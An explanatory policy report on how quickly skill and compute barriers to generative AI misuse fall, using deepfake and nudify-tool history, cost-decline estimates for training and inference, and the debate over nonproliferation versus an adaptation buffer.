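# How quickly skill and compute barriers to the misuse of generative AI erode

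## What the two barriers are and how to time their erosion

Generative misuse is the harmful use of AI systems that produce images, video, audio, text, code or designs. Some kinds require expertise or expensive hardware, which stops most people who might want to do the harm, but not always for long. In 2018 a group of reporters spent a weekend trying to make a face-swap video, in which one person's face replaces another's, and failed. By 2026 websites sold fake nudes of real people for as little as a dollar an image, according to *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a survey of these services by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London research organisation.

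Several safety policies depend on these barriers. When a company keeps a powerful model to itself, or a government limits who may buy advanced chips, the policy protects people only while misuse remains difficult or expensive for everyone else. Such a policy can be sensible even if the barrier is temporary, but whoever relies on it needs to know roughly how long the barrier will last. Estimating that requires defining the barrier and setting a rule for deciding when it has gone.

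### Skill, compute and the other obstacles

A skill barrier is the expertise a person needs to carry out a given misuse. A compute barrier is the computing hardware the misuse requires, or the money to rent it. A misuse often has both barriers, and one can be higher than the other. In 2020, the technology site Input reported remarks by Victor Riparbelli, who ran the video company Synthesia, that a highly realistic face swap still took "lots of custom work and artistry" and perhaps $100 to $300 of computing. Far more people had $300 than had the artistry, so skill was the larger barrier in that case.

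How high each barrier is depends on the person facing it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 essay by Carter Musheno for the Washington think tank CSIS, compares a harmful outcome to a gate and the resources a person already has to a ladder towards it. The rungs include expertise, money, materials, access, personnel, authority and a distribution network. AI supplies some rungs but not others. A chatbot can explain uranium enrichment, for example, but the reader still has no centrifuges. Musheno calls a capability dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm", and a constraint that limits a novice may never have limited a laboratory. Whether a barrier has fallen therefore depends on whom the claim is about. Below, it is about an ordinary person with no training or special equipment.

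Four other obstacles are easy to confuse with skill and compute:

- **Access.** A provider can refuse a request or close an account, and a shop can stop listing an app. In March 2026 researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue easily found nudify apps, which make a fake nude from an ordinary photograph, in the two main app stores. By June the same search terms no longer brought them up. Making a fake had become no harder and no dearer in those three months; finding the app had.
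- **Law.** Recent British legislation covers the creation of non-consensual intimate imagery (sexual images of a real person made or shared without consent, including synthetic ones) as well as its sharing. That raises the risk a user runs and does nothing to the difficulty of the task.
- **Motive.** People who can do a thing mostly have to want to. In the online requests and discussions that the Institute's researchers read, the wish to control or humiliate a woman mattered at least as much as sexual interest.
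- **Physical materials.** In August 2026, CSIS recounts, researchers used AI models trained on genetic sequences to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They had nearly 300 synthesised and tested, and 16 worked. Software did the generating, while the rest took DNA synthesis, a laboratory and experts.

Access and skill barriers overlap a little. If a chatbot refuses a request but answers a clever rewording of it, the refusal stops only people who do not know the trick, so it works as a skill barrier. That barrier can disappear overnight when somebody publishes the wording or launches a service that does not refuse requests.

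### Training, fine-tuning, inference and open weights

The height of the compute barrier depends on which part of the work the misuser has to do. *Training*, or building a model, costs the most. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) puts the cloud computing cost of training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at $4.6 million or more, and notes that a large training run is also a difficult engineering job for which money alone is not enough. Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, now cost far more. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates in its listing *Our latest work* (2026) that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, though that sum covers serving customers as well as training.

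*Fine-tuning* adapts a finished model with a little more training. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute, trains a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged. A handful of photographs is enough to fine-tune a general image model to produce pictures of one particular person.

*Inference* is running the model, which can cost only cents. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that in January 2025 OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam at an average of 30 cents a question.

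Training a model costs millions of dollars more than running it, which is called inference. Whether a misuser can avoid the cost of training depends on who holds the model's weights, the numerical parameters set during training. If only the developer has them, outsiders can use the model only on the developer's terms. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download, run and alter it. Pilz and colleagues observe that releasing the weights lets others bypass the compute investment that training required, and that a release cannot be reversed. The compute barrier to misusing that model therefore drops from the price of training to the price of inference on the day of release, even without any advance in chips or algorithms. Hardware may still be an obstacle, since the largest open-weight models do not fit on a home computer. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts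 the best open models that do run on a consumer graphics card a year or less behind the frontier.

So the cost of training a frontier model is a poor guide to the cost of misuse, unless the misuser would have to train one. The same goes for skill, because one competent person can do the work for thousands of others. Even someone running a nudify website can buy the expertise. Gibson, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *The Tools and Tolls of AI Nudification*, studied twenty such websites and found several that sell their image generator to other would-be operators, who set their own prices and put their own brand on it.

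### Four dates to record

Barriers wear down in stages, and four of the stages leave a public trace that somebody can date.

| Date | What a user still needs | Face swaps |
|---|---|---|
| First public demonstration | Research-level skill and the demonstrators' equipment | Late 2017 |
| First tool an expert can use | Programming knowledge and a good computer | December 2017, or soon after |
| First packaged program | A good computer, source footage, practice | By September 2018 |
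| First hosted service that needs no skill | A photograph or short clip and a small payment | Between 2018 and 2024, depending on the test |

The face-swap entries come from press reports of the time. Late in 2017, a Reddit user called "deepfakes" began posting pornographic videos with celebrities' faces in them. Fortune (2018) recounts that in December the technology site Motherboard reported that the same user had made the algorithm public; until then the technique had been confined to academics and researchers. The code was posted on GitHub, where it was available to anyone with "sufficient knowhow and a decent enough computer", in the words of an article preserved in the AI Incident Database. A packaged program, FakeApp, existed by September 2018, when Fortune mentioned it.

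A packaged program lowers the skill barrier by replacing the command line with buttons, but the compute barrier remains because the program runs on the user's own machine. A hosted service runs on the operator's machines, so the customer needs neither the technical skill nor the hardware. Hosted services can arrive long after packaged programs. In December 2019, more than a year after the release of FakeApp, a packaged program, the journalist Timothy B. Lee reported in *I created my own deepfake* that a single video had taken two weeks and $552.

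### Barrier lifetime

Barrier lifetime is the time from the first public demonstration of a capability until a person without special skill or equipment can use it cheaply. It usually runs from the first of the four dates to the last, but it can end sooner if a packaged program is easy enough to use and runs on an ordinary laptop.

The definition of barrier lifetime applies only to a fixed capability. Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* distinguishes fixed-capability targets, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid, from frontier targets, where the concern is whatever the best model can do at the time. The cost of any fixed capability falls once somebody has reached it, while the cost of reaching the frontier keeps climbing.

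Even so, the answer depends a lot on which events one picks. For face swaps, the obvious start is the Reddit videos of late 2017, though Scientific American's *Clicks, Lies and Videotape* traces fake video back to research in the late 1990s, which did not use deep learning and never improved. The end date is just as unsettled. It could be as early as 2018, since Gibson and colleagues report that some nudify sites claim to have been selling since then. Axios' *How to create your own personal deepfake* (2023) describes a commercial service that turned a customer's two-minute video into a talking double and required "no specialized skill". Axios' *Deepfakes are easy to make, but also easy to detect* (2024) describes a reporter at a hacker conference in August 2024 who swapped faces with Meghan Markle in about ten seconds.

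| Start | End: 2018 (sites' own claims) | End: September 2023 (video double) | End: August 2024 (ten-second swap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1990s research | About 20 years | About 25 years | About 26 years |
| December 2017 | A year at most | 5 years 9 months | 6 years 8 months |

All three end dates have problems, and much of the spread in the table comes from treating three slightly different capabilities as one. The 2018 date relies on the sellers' claims and concerns nudes rather than face swaps in video. The 2023 service made a double of a customer who supplied the footage, which differs from putting a stranger's face on somebody else's body. The ten-second swap took place in a lab that the organisers had set up for visitors.

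The date when the skill barrier fell also depends on the quality required. It may have fallen in 2018 for recognisable fakes, but it was still up four years later for convincing ones. Scientific American's *A Nixon Deepfake, a 'Moon Disaster' Speech and an Information Ecosystem at Risk* mentions practitioners who say that almost anyone with some coding experience can make a face swap in as little as five minutes. The fake that the article is about, an attempt at the best one technically possible, took a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology more than half a year. In March 2022, after a clumsy fake of the Ukrainian president announcing surrender, Fortune (2022) guessed that perhaps a few dozen people in the world could produce a convincing one. By June 2026, a team at Utah Valley University had made a convincing deepfake on students' own laptops within days, the Daily Herald reported.

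"Convincing" can be measured, at least for still images. Epoch AI found that US adults correctly identified AI-generated pictures from early versions of the image generator Midjourney about 71% of the time, but pictures from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, which is close to guessing. With a test like this, researchers can define the quality bar as a score and date when models reach it.

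"Cheaply" also needs a number, because a person with no skill could always hire someone who had it. Commissioned deepfake videos cost an average of $87.50 on one now-defunct forum, while purchases on the nudify sites that Gibson and colleagues examined averaged $0.64. The first figure is for made-to-order video and the second is mostly for automated stills, so the comparison overstates the fall in price for any one product. It still shows how much the timing depends on the threshold. If $100 counts as cheap, the skill barrier was already down for anyone who could find the forum.

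Policy writers use a related term, the adaptation buffer, for the period in which society can prepare defences before a capability becomes widespread. Its start date is also unsettled. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, starts the period when a capability is first demonstrated. Toner starts it when people can clearly forecast the capability, and holds that it has already begun for AI help in making known pathogens. Under Toner's definition, the buffer can start before any demonstration, and it may be longer than the barrier lifetime for the same capability.

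A figure for how long a barrier lasted is therefore usable only if it comes with the task, the standard of quality, the price that counts as cheap, and the two events that mark the start and end of the period. Where those events are disputed, a range reflects the uncertainty better than a single number.

### Why harm needs its own measurement

A barrier falls when people become able to do something they couldn't do before, but the harm they actually cause can rise earlier or later than that.

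Harm came earlier with face swaps, at the very start of the period being timed. The first videos put famous women into pornography when hardly anyone knew how to make one. A few skilled people can do a great deal of damage if others share their work. In January 2024, a single post of AI-generated sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift drew over 45 million views within 17 hours. The audience made that reach possible, and it hardly depended on how many people could make such images.

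Harm can also come late or not at all because other obstacles remain. A would-be attacker may lack a motive, fear prosecution, or have no way to obtain a pathogen. Defences may also improve in the meantime.

The two events therefore need different evidence. Release dates, price lists and trials in which novices attempt a task are evidence about the barrier. Surveys of victims, court records and incident logs are evidence about the harm, and neither kind can replace the other. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted nudify websites and their visitors, but states that it did not try to quantify the damage to the people depicted. In cybersecurity, even two measures of harm conflict. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public tally of reported attacks in which the attackers used AI, lists 177 for 2026 up to mid-November, compared with 80 for all of 2025. Edelman, in *US adults are no more likely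 to face cyber incidents*, found no detectable rise between June and September 2026 in the share of Americans affected by cyber incidents of any kind. The tally's compilers warn that they can count only attacks that somebody noticed and wrote up. Their total also does not show when a skill barrier fell, because in 197 of the 289 attacks recorded since 2023 the AI was assisting a human attacker, who may already have been an expert.

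## Models of how falling costs spread a capability

Anyone who has to decide now whether a barrier will hold for another year or another ten can't wait for incident logs. They need a model of how a capability spreads from the few people who can afford it to everyone else. Pilz and colleagues built one for the compute barrier, but it leaves out skill almost entirely. Skill needs a separate model, which would hardly involve the price of computing.

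### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues model the conversion of money into performance in two stages. A developer spends i dollars on computing, which buys b = H(i) operations, where H is the price-performance of the hardware. Training with those operations yields a model of performance p = A(b), where A is the efficiency of the algorithms. They call the combined function, p = A(H(i)), compute efficiency. Both parts improve over time, and the gains multiply. If a dollar buys twice as many operations and a better algorithm needs a third as many, the cost of a given performance falls to a sixth.

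Image recognition offers a rough check. Pilz and colleagues cite evidence that the price-performance of AI chips doubled about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the computing needed for image recognition every nine months. Together, those rates would cut costs by a factor of about 3.6 a year. The actual price of training a program to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, a factor of about 3.8 a year. The match is a little weaker as evidence than it looks, because the estimate for algorithms comes from the same task.

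Falling costs have two effects, which *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) described for training data. Under the access effect, more people can reach a fixed level of performance. Under the performance effect, a fixed budget buys a better model than before. The paper noted, for example, that a deepfake technique that needed thousands of hours of video would be much less disruptive than one that could work from 32 frames, as one system did at the time.

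Pilz and colleagues applied the two effects to compute for three kinds of actor: a company that spends heavily to advance the frontier, a smaller firm, and an individual. The heavy spender reaches a dangerous capability first. The smaller firm can afford it later, and eventually the individual can too. By then the heavy spender has a more capable model, because the same efficiency gains have increased what its money buys. Governments can therefore look for most new dangers in a handful of large companies, and those companies may have stronger models to use for defense when a capability spreads.

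That picture has exceptions. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about a thousandth as much computing as GPT-3, so there might never be a period when only the largest developers can build a hazardous biological design tool. The leaders' advantage also shrinks when performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra spending has improved them almost not at all since. Fake photographs are close to that point because people can barely tell them from real ones, so the owner of next year's image generator will have little advantage over someone using this year's.

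### How long a small budget has to wait

The access effect becomes a date once it has numbers in it. Suppose a capability costs C dollars today and the cost falls by a factor of r every year. After t years it costs C / r^t. An actor with a budget of B dollars can afford it after T years, when C / r^T = B. Rearranging and taking natural logarithms gives

T = ln(C/B) / ln(r)

If a capability costs $1,000,000 and a person has $1,000, the ratio C/B is 1,000 and its natural logarithm is about 6.9. The time until the person can afford the capability then depends only on r, the rate at which its cost falls.

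| Yearly factor r | What gets cheaper | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.37 | Computing on AI chips | About 22 years |
| 4.1 | Training to a fixed performance | 4.9 years |
| 13 | Running a model to reach a fixed score | 2.7 years |

The 1.37 is an older estimate of how fast AI chips improve per dollar, and it assumes no progress in algorithms. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the figure at 1.49 since 2023, which would shorten the wait to about 17 years. The 4.1 multiplies 1.37 by a threefold yearly saving from better training algorithms, which is within the two- to sixfold range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The 13 is Roodman and Bye's estimate for inference and does not apply to the cost of training.

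Applying 13 to a training run gives a wait of under three years before an individual can manage it, while the training rate gives almost five. Training and inference costs can even move in opposite directions, because a developer can make a model cheaper to run by training a smaller one for longer, which raises the training bill. Inference prices also fall for commercial reasons. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge a premium for a newly reached level of performance until competitors catch up. They find that the decline slows from 75-fold a year at first to 4.7-fold a year two years later, so r is not constant. At 4.7, the wait in the example is about four and a half years.

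The date depends on how prices are measured. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, adjusted the posted prices of thousands of models for quality and found that they fell by a factor of only about 2.1 a year, which would make the wait more than nine years. The price per completed task had stopped falling, because newer models use more text to reason, so the formula gives no date for that measure. A misuser will look for the cheapest model that is good enough, which is what Roodman and Bye priced. Zhu's per-task figure is probably more accurate for long jobs in which a model works through many steps.

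Estimates for training are just as uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a given capability falls by a factor of six each year, with a range from no fall to a factor of 50. Combined with Epoch AI's figure for chips, that range gives a wait of between 1.6 and 17 years.

The wait for a capability to become affordable grows only with the logarithm of its starting cost. At r = 4.1, a person with $1,000 waits just 1.6 years longer for a capability that starts out ten times as expensive. A group with $100,000 can afford any given capability more than three years before that person. Organised criminals may therefore be able to afford it long before a lone amateur can.

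### What happens when the assumptions fail

Pilz and colleagues assume that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from efficiency gains, and that actors can use only models they have trained themselves. They acknowledge that these are simplifications, and all three are false to some degree.

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training frontier models rises 3.5-fold a year. This growth in spending widens the leaders' advantage and brings forward the first demonstration of a given capability, to a time when it is still very expensive. It does not by itself delay the day when an individual can afford that capability. The period between the first demonstration and that day is therefore longer, which gives more years of warning.

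The efficiency gains are unequal too. Leading companies now keep many of their best methods secret, and some design their own chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that large training runs have also gained more than small ones. An earlier estimate was that training algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations on small models and added others from published work, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale. Much of the remainder came from changes that help mainly at large scale, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

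A 22,000-fold gain over eleven years is about 2.5-fold a year, and a hundredfold gain is about 1.5-fold. If chips improve at Epoch AI's rate, the person with $1,000 would wait a little over five years at the faster pace and more than eight at the slower one. Gundlach and colleagues trained only very small models, so their account of large runs is partly extrapolation. But an individual could afford only small runs, and for those the usual rates look too fast.

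A misuser who can download a finished model does not have to wait for training costs to fall. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train in 2023. At r = 4.1, a person with $1,000 could expect to train its equal in about 2031. Epoch AI found that open models lag by a year or less, so nobody had to wait that long for the capability. Once weights are public, C is the cost of running the model plus any fine-tuning, and if C is already below B, the misuser can use the model immediately. The compute barrier therefore lasts for T or until somebody releases comparable weights, whichever comes sooner.

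The release may also be involuntary. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama, a language model that Meta was sharing with researchers on request, leaked online within a week. For open-weight models, the yearly fall in training costs mainly affects how many organisations can release one. A single developer's decision can affect how long an individual waits for a capability more than years of progress in chips.

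### Skill as a chain of steps

Cheap computing is of little use to somebody who doesn't know what to do with it. One way to model skill is to treat a misuse as a chain of steps that all have to work. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the probability of overall success is the product of the separate probabilities:

P = p1 × p2 × … × pn

In a hypothetical project with ten steps, eight involve reading, planning and calculation, and a novice gets each of them right half the time. The other two are hands-on steps at which the novice succeeds one time in ten. The novice's chance of completing all ten steps is 0.5^8 × 0.1^2, or about 1 in 25,600. If an AI model raises the success rate on each of the eight desk steps to 0.95 but doesn't help with the hands-on ones, the chance rises to 0.95^8 × 0.1^2, which is about 0.7%, or 1 in 150.

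Success has become 170 times as likely, but the novice still fails more than 99 times in 100. A person who hears only one of these facts will badly misjudge the risk. Any further danger would come mainly from improvement on the hands-on steps. Perfect advice on the eight desk steps would raise P only to 1%, while raising the chance of success on each of the two hands-on steps from 0.1 to 0.5 would raise it to about 17%. An evaluation that scores only written answers can therefore record a huge improvement while missing the steps that hold the novice back. Those steps often depend on tacit knowledge, which people pick up by practice or from one another.

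The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that the novice gets only one attempt at each step. If the novice could try each hands-on step twenty times, with the same one-in-ten chance every time, the probability of succeeding at least once would be 88%, and overall success would be about 50%. Real retries are seldom independent, since somebody with poor technique tends to repeat the same mistake. They also use up materials and time and may attract attention. Even so, the protection comes as much from the consequences of failing as from the difficulty of the step. Software has little such protection, because rerunning a failed program takes almost no time or money.

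People can also shorten the chain of steps by having someone else do some of them. A nudify website leaves its customer only two steps, and hiring an expert can shorten a harder project if the expert is willing to help.

### Rare severe harms and common small ones

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) separates the probability that a misuse attempt succeeds from the expected harm if it does. Multiplying these two by the number of attempts gives the total expected harm.

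For a rare and severe harm such as a biological attack, even a P of 0.7% is worrying. If 100 novices tried, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 49%, compared with 0.4% before they had AI. Yet the change could go unnoticed for years. If only ten tried, there would be a 94% chance that all of them failed, and the incident record would look the same as it did before the barrier dropped. An absence of attacks is therefore weak evidence that such a barrier remains.

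For common small harms, by contrast, the total depends mostly on how many people try, because the chains are short, P is already high, and people lose little when an attempt fails. When the task gets easier, more people try, and the harm can grow much faster than P does. A partial barrier is therefore worth keeping. If a little friction deters nine in ten would-be users, it prevents roughly nine-tenths of the harm. The same friction against a severe attack also cuts the expected harm by nine-tenths, but the remaining attempts may still be more than a society can accept. Common harms also produce many cases from which victims, police and companies can learn which countermeasures work, while a catastrophe may have no earlier cases to learn from.

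### The adaptation buffer

Toner's core argument against nonproliferation as a way to manage misuse is that if the cost of any fixed capability keeps falling, a policy of keeping it scarce has to counteract that trend forever. She accepts that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, that some people will attempt them, and that society cannot reliably stop them. But she disputes that the only answer is to prevent the spread of dangerous models indefinitely, a position she attributes to a paper by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. Their plan is to track advanced chips, guard model weights, and build safeguards into the models.

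Toner compares controlling a fixed AI capability to controlling uranium if the amount needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on the AI capability would likewise become more invasive and less effective each year. The number of developers to watch was already growing in 2024, when Bernardi and colleagues cited an estimate that 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3.

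Her alternative is to use the adaptation buffer to prepare defences. Governments and companies can lengthen the buffer by forecasting new capabilities earlier and by temporarily holding back their release. They can use the time for measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and helping power grid operators tighten security.

Bernardi and colleagues sort defences against misuse by where they interrupt the path to harm. Some make misuse harder or riskier to attempt, some stop an attempt from succeeding, and some limit the damage afterwards. In the chain model, a defence that cuts the probability of completing any one step from 0.95 to 0.095 also cuts the attacker's overall chance of success to a tenth. The defence doesn't have to be perfect, and it keeps working after the AI model has spread.

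An early forecast helps only if someone acts on it soon enough to have a defence in use before the barrier falls. The earlier example allows nearly five years for an individual who must train the model from scratch, which is enough for a good deal of preparation. Open weights may leave a year or less, and much of the time between deciding to build a defence and putting it into use goes to procurement, staff training and law-making, which do not speed up when AI does.

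Cybersecurity provided a test in 2026. In April, Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, without releasing its weights. According to Lambert's *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), the open-weight model GLM-5.3 reached the same threshold within about five months. Lambert at first saw little public sign of damage and argued that releasing Mythos's weights in April would have been more or less fine. In October, a rush of critical flaws in widely used software were disclosed. Lambert largely stood by his view but admitted to being nervous about it. By the end of that month, he thought the chaos was still confined to organisations running large digital products.

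So the buffer was short, and the outcome fell between business as usual and the disaster some had predicted. Part of the explanation is that attacks also require a chain of steps. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from the computer of anyone who opened it in Firefox, but an attacker would still have had to get victims to visit the page.

Some dangers may have no adequate defence, however long the buffer. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. A better model doesn't help the defender if the problem has no solution, or if both sides have reached a performance ceiling. Toner would reply that defence is wider than a contest between models, since masks and disease monitoring work against pathogens nobody has identified yet. That argument is strong for outbreaks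 that spread slowly enough to catch, but much weaker for sexual deepfakes, where the harm can be complete once an image reaches the victim's classmates.

Existing defences can also go unused. In Tucker and colleagues' model, the effect of wider access on misuse depends partly on how quickly defenders adopt their own tools, and adoption is slow for mostly non-technical reasons. Pilz and colleagues note that the companies with the best models have no particular incentive to protect everyone else, and a defensive system may need legal permission to operate inside sensitive networks or read private messages. Software fixes must also be installed before they protect anyone. Toner concedes that overhauling the security of critical infrastructure could take longer than the buffer allows, and that a new technique might suddenly make models already in circulation far more dangerous, leaving no buffer.

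A different objection is that withholding models hurts the people the buffer is meant to help. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that defenders outnumber attackers, own more computing power and can check software before they release it. He adds that skilled attackers can already break into any organisation they want. On this view, delay mostly deprives defenders. Saxe also points out that AI tools for deceiving people had been around for years without transforming crime, but he was writing in July, before the October disclosures. His case is strongest where the same tool finds a flaw and helps to fix it, and where the defender can install the fix quickly. Old hospital equipment and neglected industrial systems don't meet these conditions, and neither does biology, where designing a pathogen doesn't help to vaccinate a population.

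Giving vetted defenders early access answers part of Saxe's objection and is compatible with Toner's approach. The harder disagreement is over capabilities that favour attackers so heavily that no defence can be ready in time. For those, Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, think governments may have to delay the spread, including by controlling access to compute. Toner's uranium comparison still applies, because such controls have to cover smaller and smaller actors as costs fall. Restrictions on laboratory equipment and synthetic DNA, which Pilz and colleagues also recommend, avoid some of that difficulty because they target steps that a cheaper AI model does not make easier.

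## How fast AI performance gets cheaper and reaches ordinary computers

How long someone with a small budget must wait to afford a capability depends mostly on how fast its cost falls. Roodman and Bye estimate that the cost of getting a given capability from a finished model falls by a factor of 13 each year. Other researchers measuring nearly the same thing found factors of 5 and of less than 2, and most of the disagreement comes from what each of them counted as the price. A misuser who wants to run a model at home, where no provider can watch, must also wait for somebody to publish a model that is good enough, and then one that is small enough for a home computer. Release dates suggest that this second wait lasts months rather than years.

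### How Epoch AI priced a fixed score

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracks the cost of reaching set scores on five benchmarks, or standard tests, of mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. Price lists alone would not show this cost, because companies charge by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes, and the number of tokens needed can change. Huxiu's *当“思考”开始像电一样便宜* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, explains how an answer can cost more even as tokens get cheaper. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a model needs thirty times as many to work through a hard problem, the answer costs three times as much.

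Roodman therefore measured the cost of reaching a given score. The same model usually scores higher if the user pays for more tokens per question, so each model has a curve of score against cost rather than a single point. Comparing the curves of all available models shows the cheapest way to reach, say, 70% on a science exam. Repeating the comparison for later dates gives a price history for that score.

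The lowest cost fell by about 47% a quarter on average. At that rate, about 8% of the original cost remains after a year (0.53 to the fourth power), a 13-fold fall. Coarser evidence suggests a similar pace back to November 2021, when OpenAI fully released GPT-3.

The example that Roodman and Bye chose is much steeper than the average. It starts from the 30 cents a question that o3 needed in January 2025 to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for $0.0004, or four hundredths of a cent. That is a 725-fold fall. At 13-fold a year the price would have dropped about 47-fold, to a little over half a cent. Prices do fall fastest when a score is new, but this one kept up a rate of roughly 80-fold a year for the whole period, so it is a poor guide to what usually happens. (The 75% appears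 to be corrected for guessing. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast it could reshape* (2026) gives the threshold as 81.25%, which is what a candidate would get by knowing three-quarters of the answers and guessing the rest from four options.)

How fast costs fall also depends on the subject. They fell 7- to 10-fold a year on the game-based puzzles and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. The decline was not always steady. TechSpot points out that the cost of a given score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in the middle of 2026.

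### The comparison with older technologies

Roodman and Bye estimate that AI has become cheaper four times faster than DNA sequencing, six times faster than computing, 18 times faster than lithium batteries and 54 times faster than electricity. These ratios compare the logarithms of the yearly factors, so "four times faster" means that the price halves in a quarter of the time. AI became about 13 times cheaper in a year, and at its own yearly rate DNA sequencing would take four years to do the same. Sequencing therefore became about 1.9 times cheaper each year, rather than 13/4, or 3.25, times. TechSpot's battery figures confirm this reading. A hundredfold fall between 1991 and 2024 is about 13% a year, which compounds over 18 years to a roughly 12-fold fall, close to AI's fall in one year.

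| Technology | How many times faster AI's cost fell | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| AI at a fixed score | | About 3 months |
| DNA sequencing | 4 | About 13 months |
| Computing, up to 2001 | 6 | About 19 months |
| Lithium batteries | 18 | About 5 years |
| Electricity, century to 1973 | 54 | About 15 years |

The ranking is probably right because the gaps are so large, but the exact ratios are less reliable. The detailed AI data start in 2023, while the battery series covers more than three decades and the computing series about sixty years. The price of reaching any one AI score also falls more slowly as the score ages, so a short record with many new scores will show a faster decline than a long one.

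The units also differ, because a kilowatt-hour was the same in 1973 as in 1900, but a benchmark score can lose some of its meaning once the questions leak into training data. Zhu tested nine benchmarks and found signs of such leakage in six, although other differences between older and newer models could have produced the same pattern.

### Why other studies find a slower fall

An earlier Epoch AI study gave even higher estimates, with token prices falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the milestone. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The fastest falls all came in the study's last year of data, and Epoch AI warned that they might not last.

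Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, got lower figures by accounting for the tokens each model used. They took the lowest price on offer for each model from old price lists in the Internet Archive, covering April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied that price by the number of tokens Epoch AI had logged for the model on its tests, which gave the cost of running the whole test. They then estimated how that cost changed over time among models with the same score, leaving out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score.

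| Test | Yearly fall, all models | 90% interval | Yearly fall, open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6-fold |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | Too few models |

The software result is based on 13 data points and is consistent with no fall. The other two results are closer to Epoch AI's figure of 13 than they look from the headline figures alone, since 13 is well inside the interval for mathematics and just above the one for science.

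Timing probably explains part of the remaining difference. The data in *The Price of Progress* begin after the cost declines of 2023 and end before the middle of 2026, when GPT-5.6 Luna came out and the cost of FrontierMath scores dropped. The rest may come from how each study treats cheap settings. Roodman looked for the cheapest combination of model and token budget that reached a score, whereas Gundlach and colleagues used the token counts from tests that Epoch AI had already run. A model that could have scored 75% on a small budget, but took the test on a large one, would look more expensive in their data than in Roodman's.

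In both studies, how fast the cost of reaching a score fell depended heavily on how long ago models first reached it. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by science score, costs fell 31-fold a year in the highest group and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. Misuse that needs only a weak model will get cheaper slowly from now on, but it is already very cheap.

Zhu's estimate is the furthest from 13, because he wanted a price index for the whole market, like those that statistical agencies publish. He related 21,024 posted token prices to a capability score for each model and found that the price of a given capability fell about 1.7-fold a year from January 2025 to July 2026. Adding August 2026 raises that to 2.1, and other reasonable ways of handling errors in the capability scores, still ending in July, give estimates from 1.4 to 2.4. Removing the six suspect benchmarks barely changed how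 the models ranked but cut the fastest estimate from 2.4 to about 1.5, so researchers who agree on which models are better can evidently still disagree widely about how fast a given capability is getting cheaper.

In his data, companies hardly ever cut the price of a model already on sale. Costs drop when a new model does more for about the same money. Two months, February and September 2025, account for half of the total change. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was among the February arrivals. The index didn't fall between January and July 2026. A smooth yearly factor is therefore a bad way to forecast the next six months, even though it is a fair summary of several years.

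The figure in Zhu's data closest to Roodman's is the price of the cheapest listing above a fixed level of capability, and even that fell only 1.6- to 2.3-fold a year. It is a price per token, so it misses any saving from models that need fewer tokens to get an answer right. Zhu also tried to estimate a price per completed task, but his token counts came from a single measurement in mid-2026 and covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier. The results are compatible with either a rise or a fall in that price. They don't show that it has stopped falling, and they can't be used to test Roodman's result.

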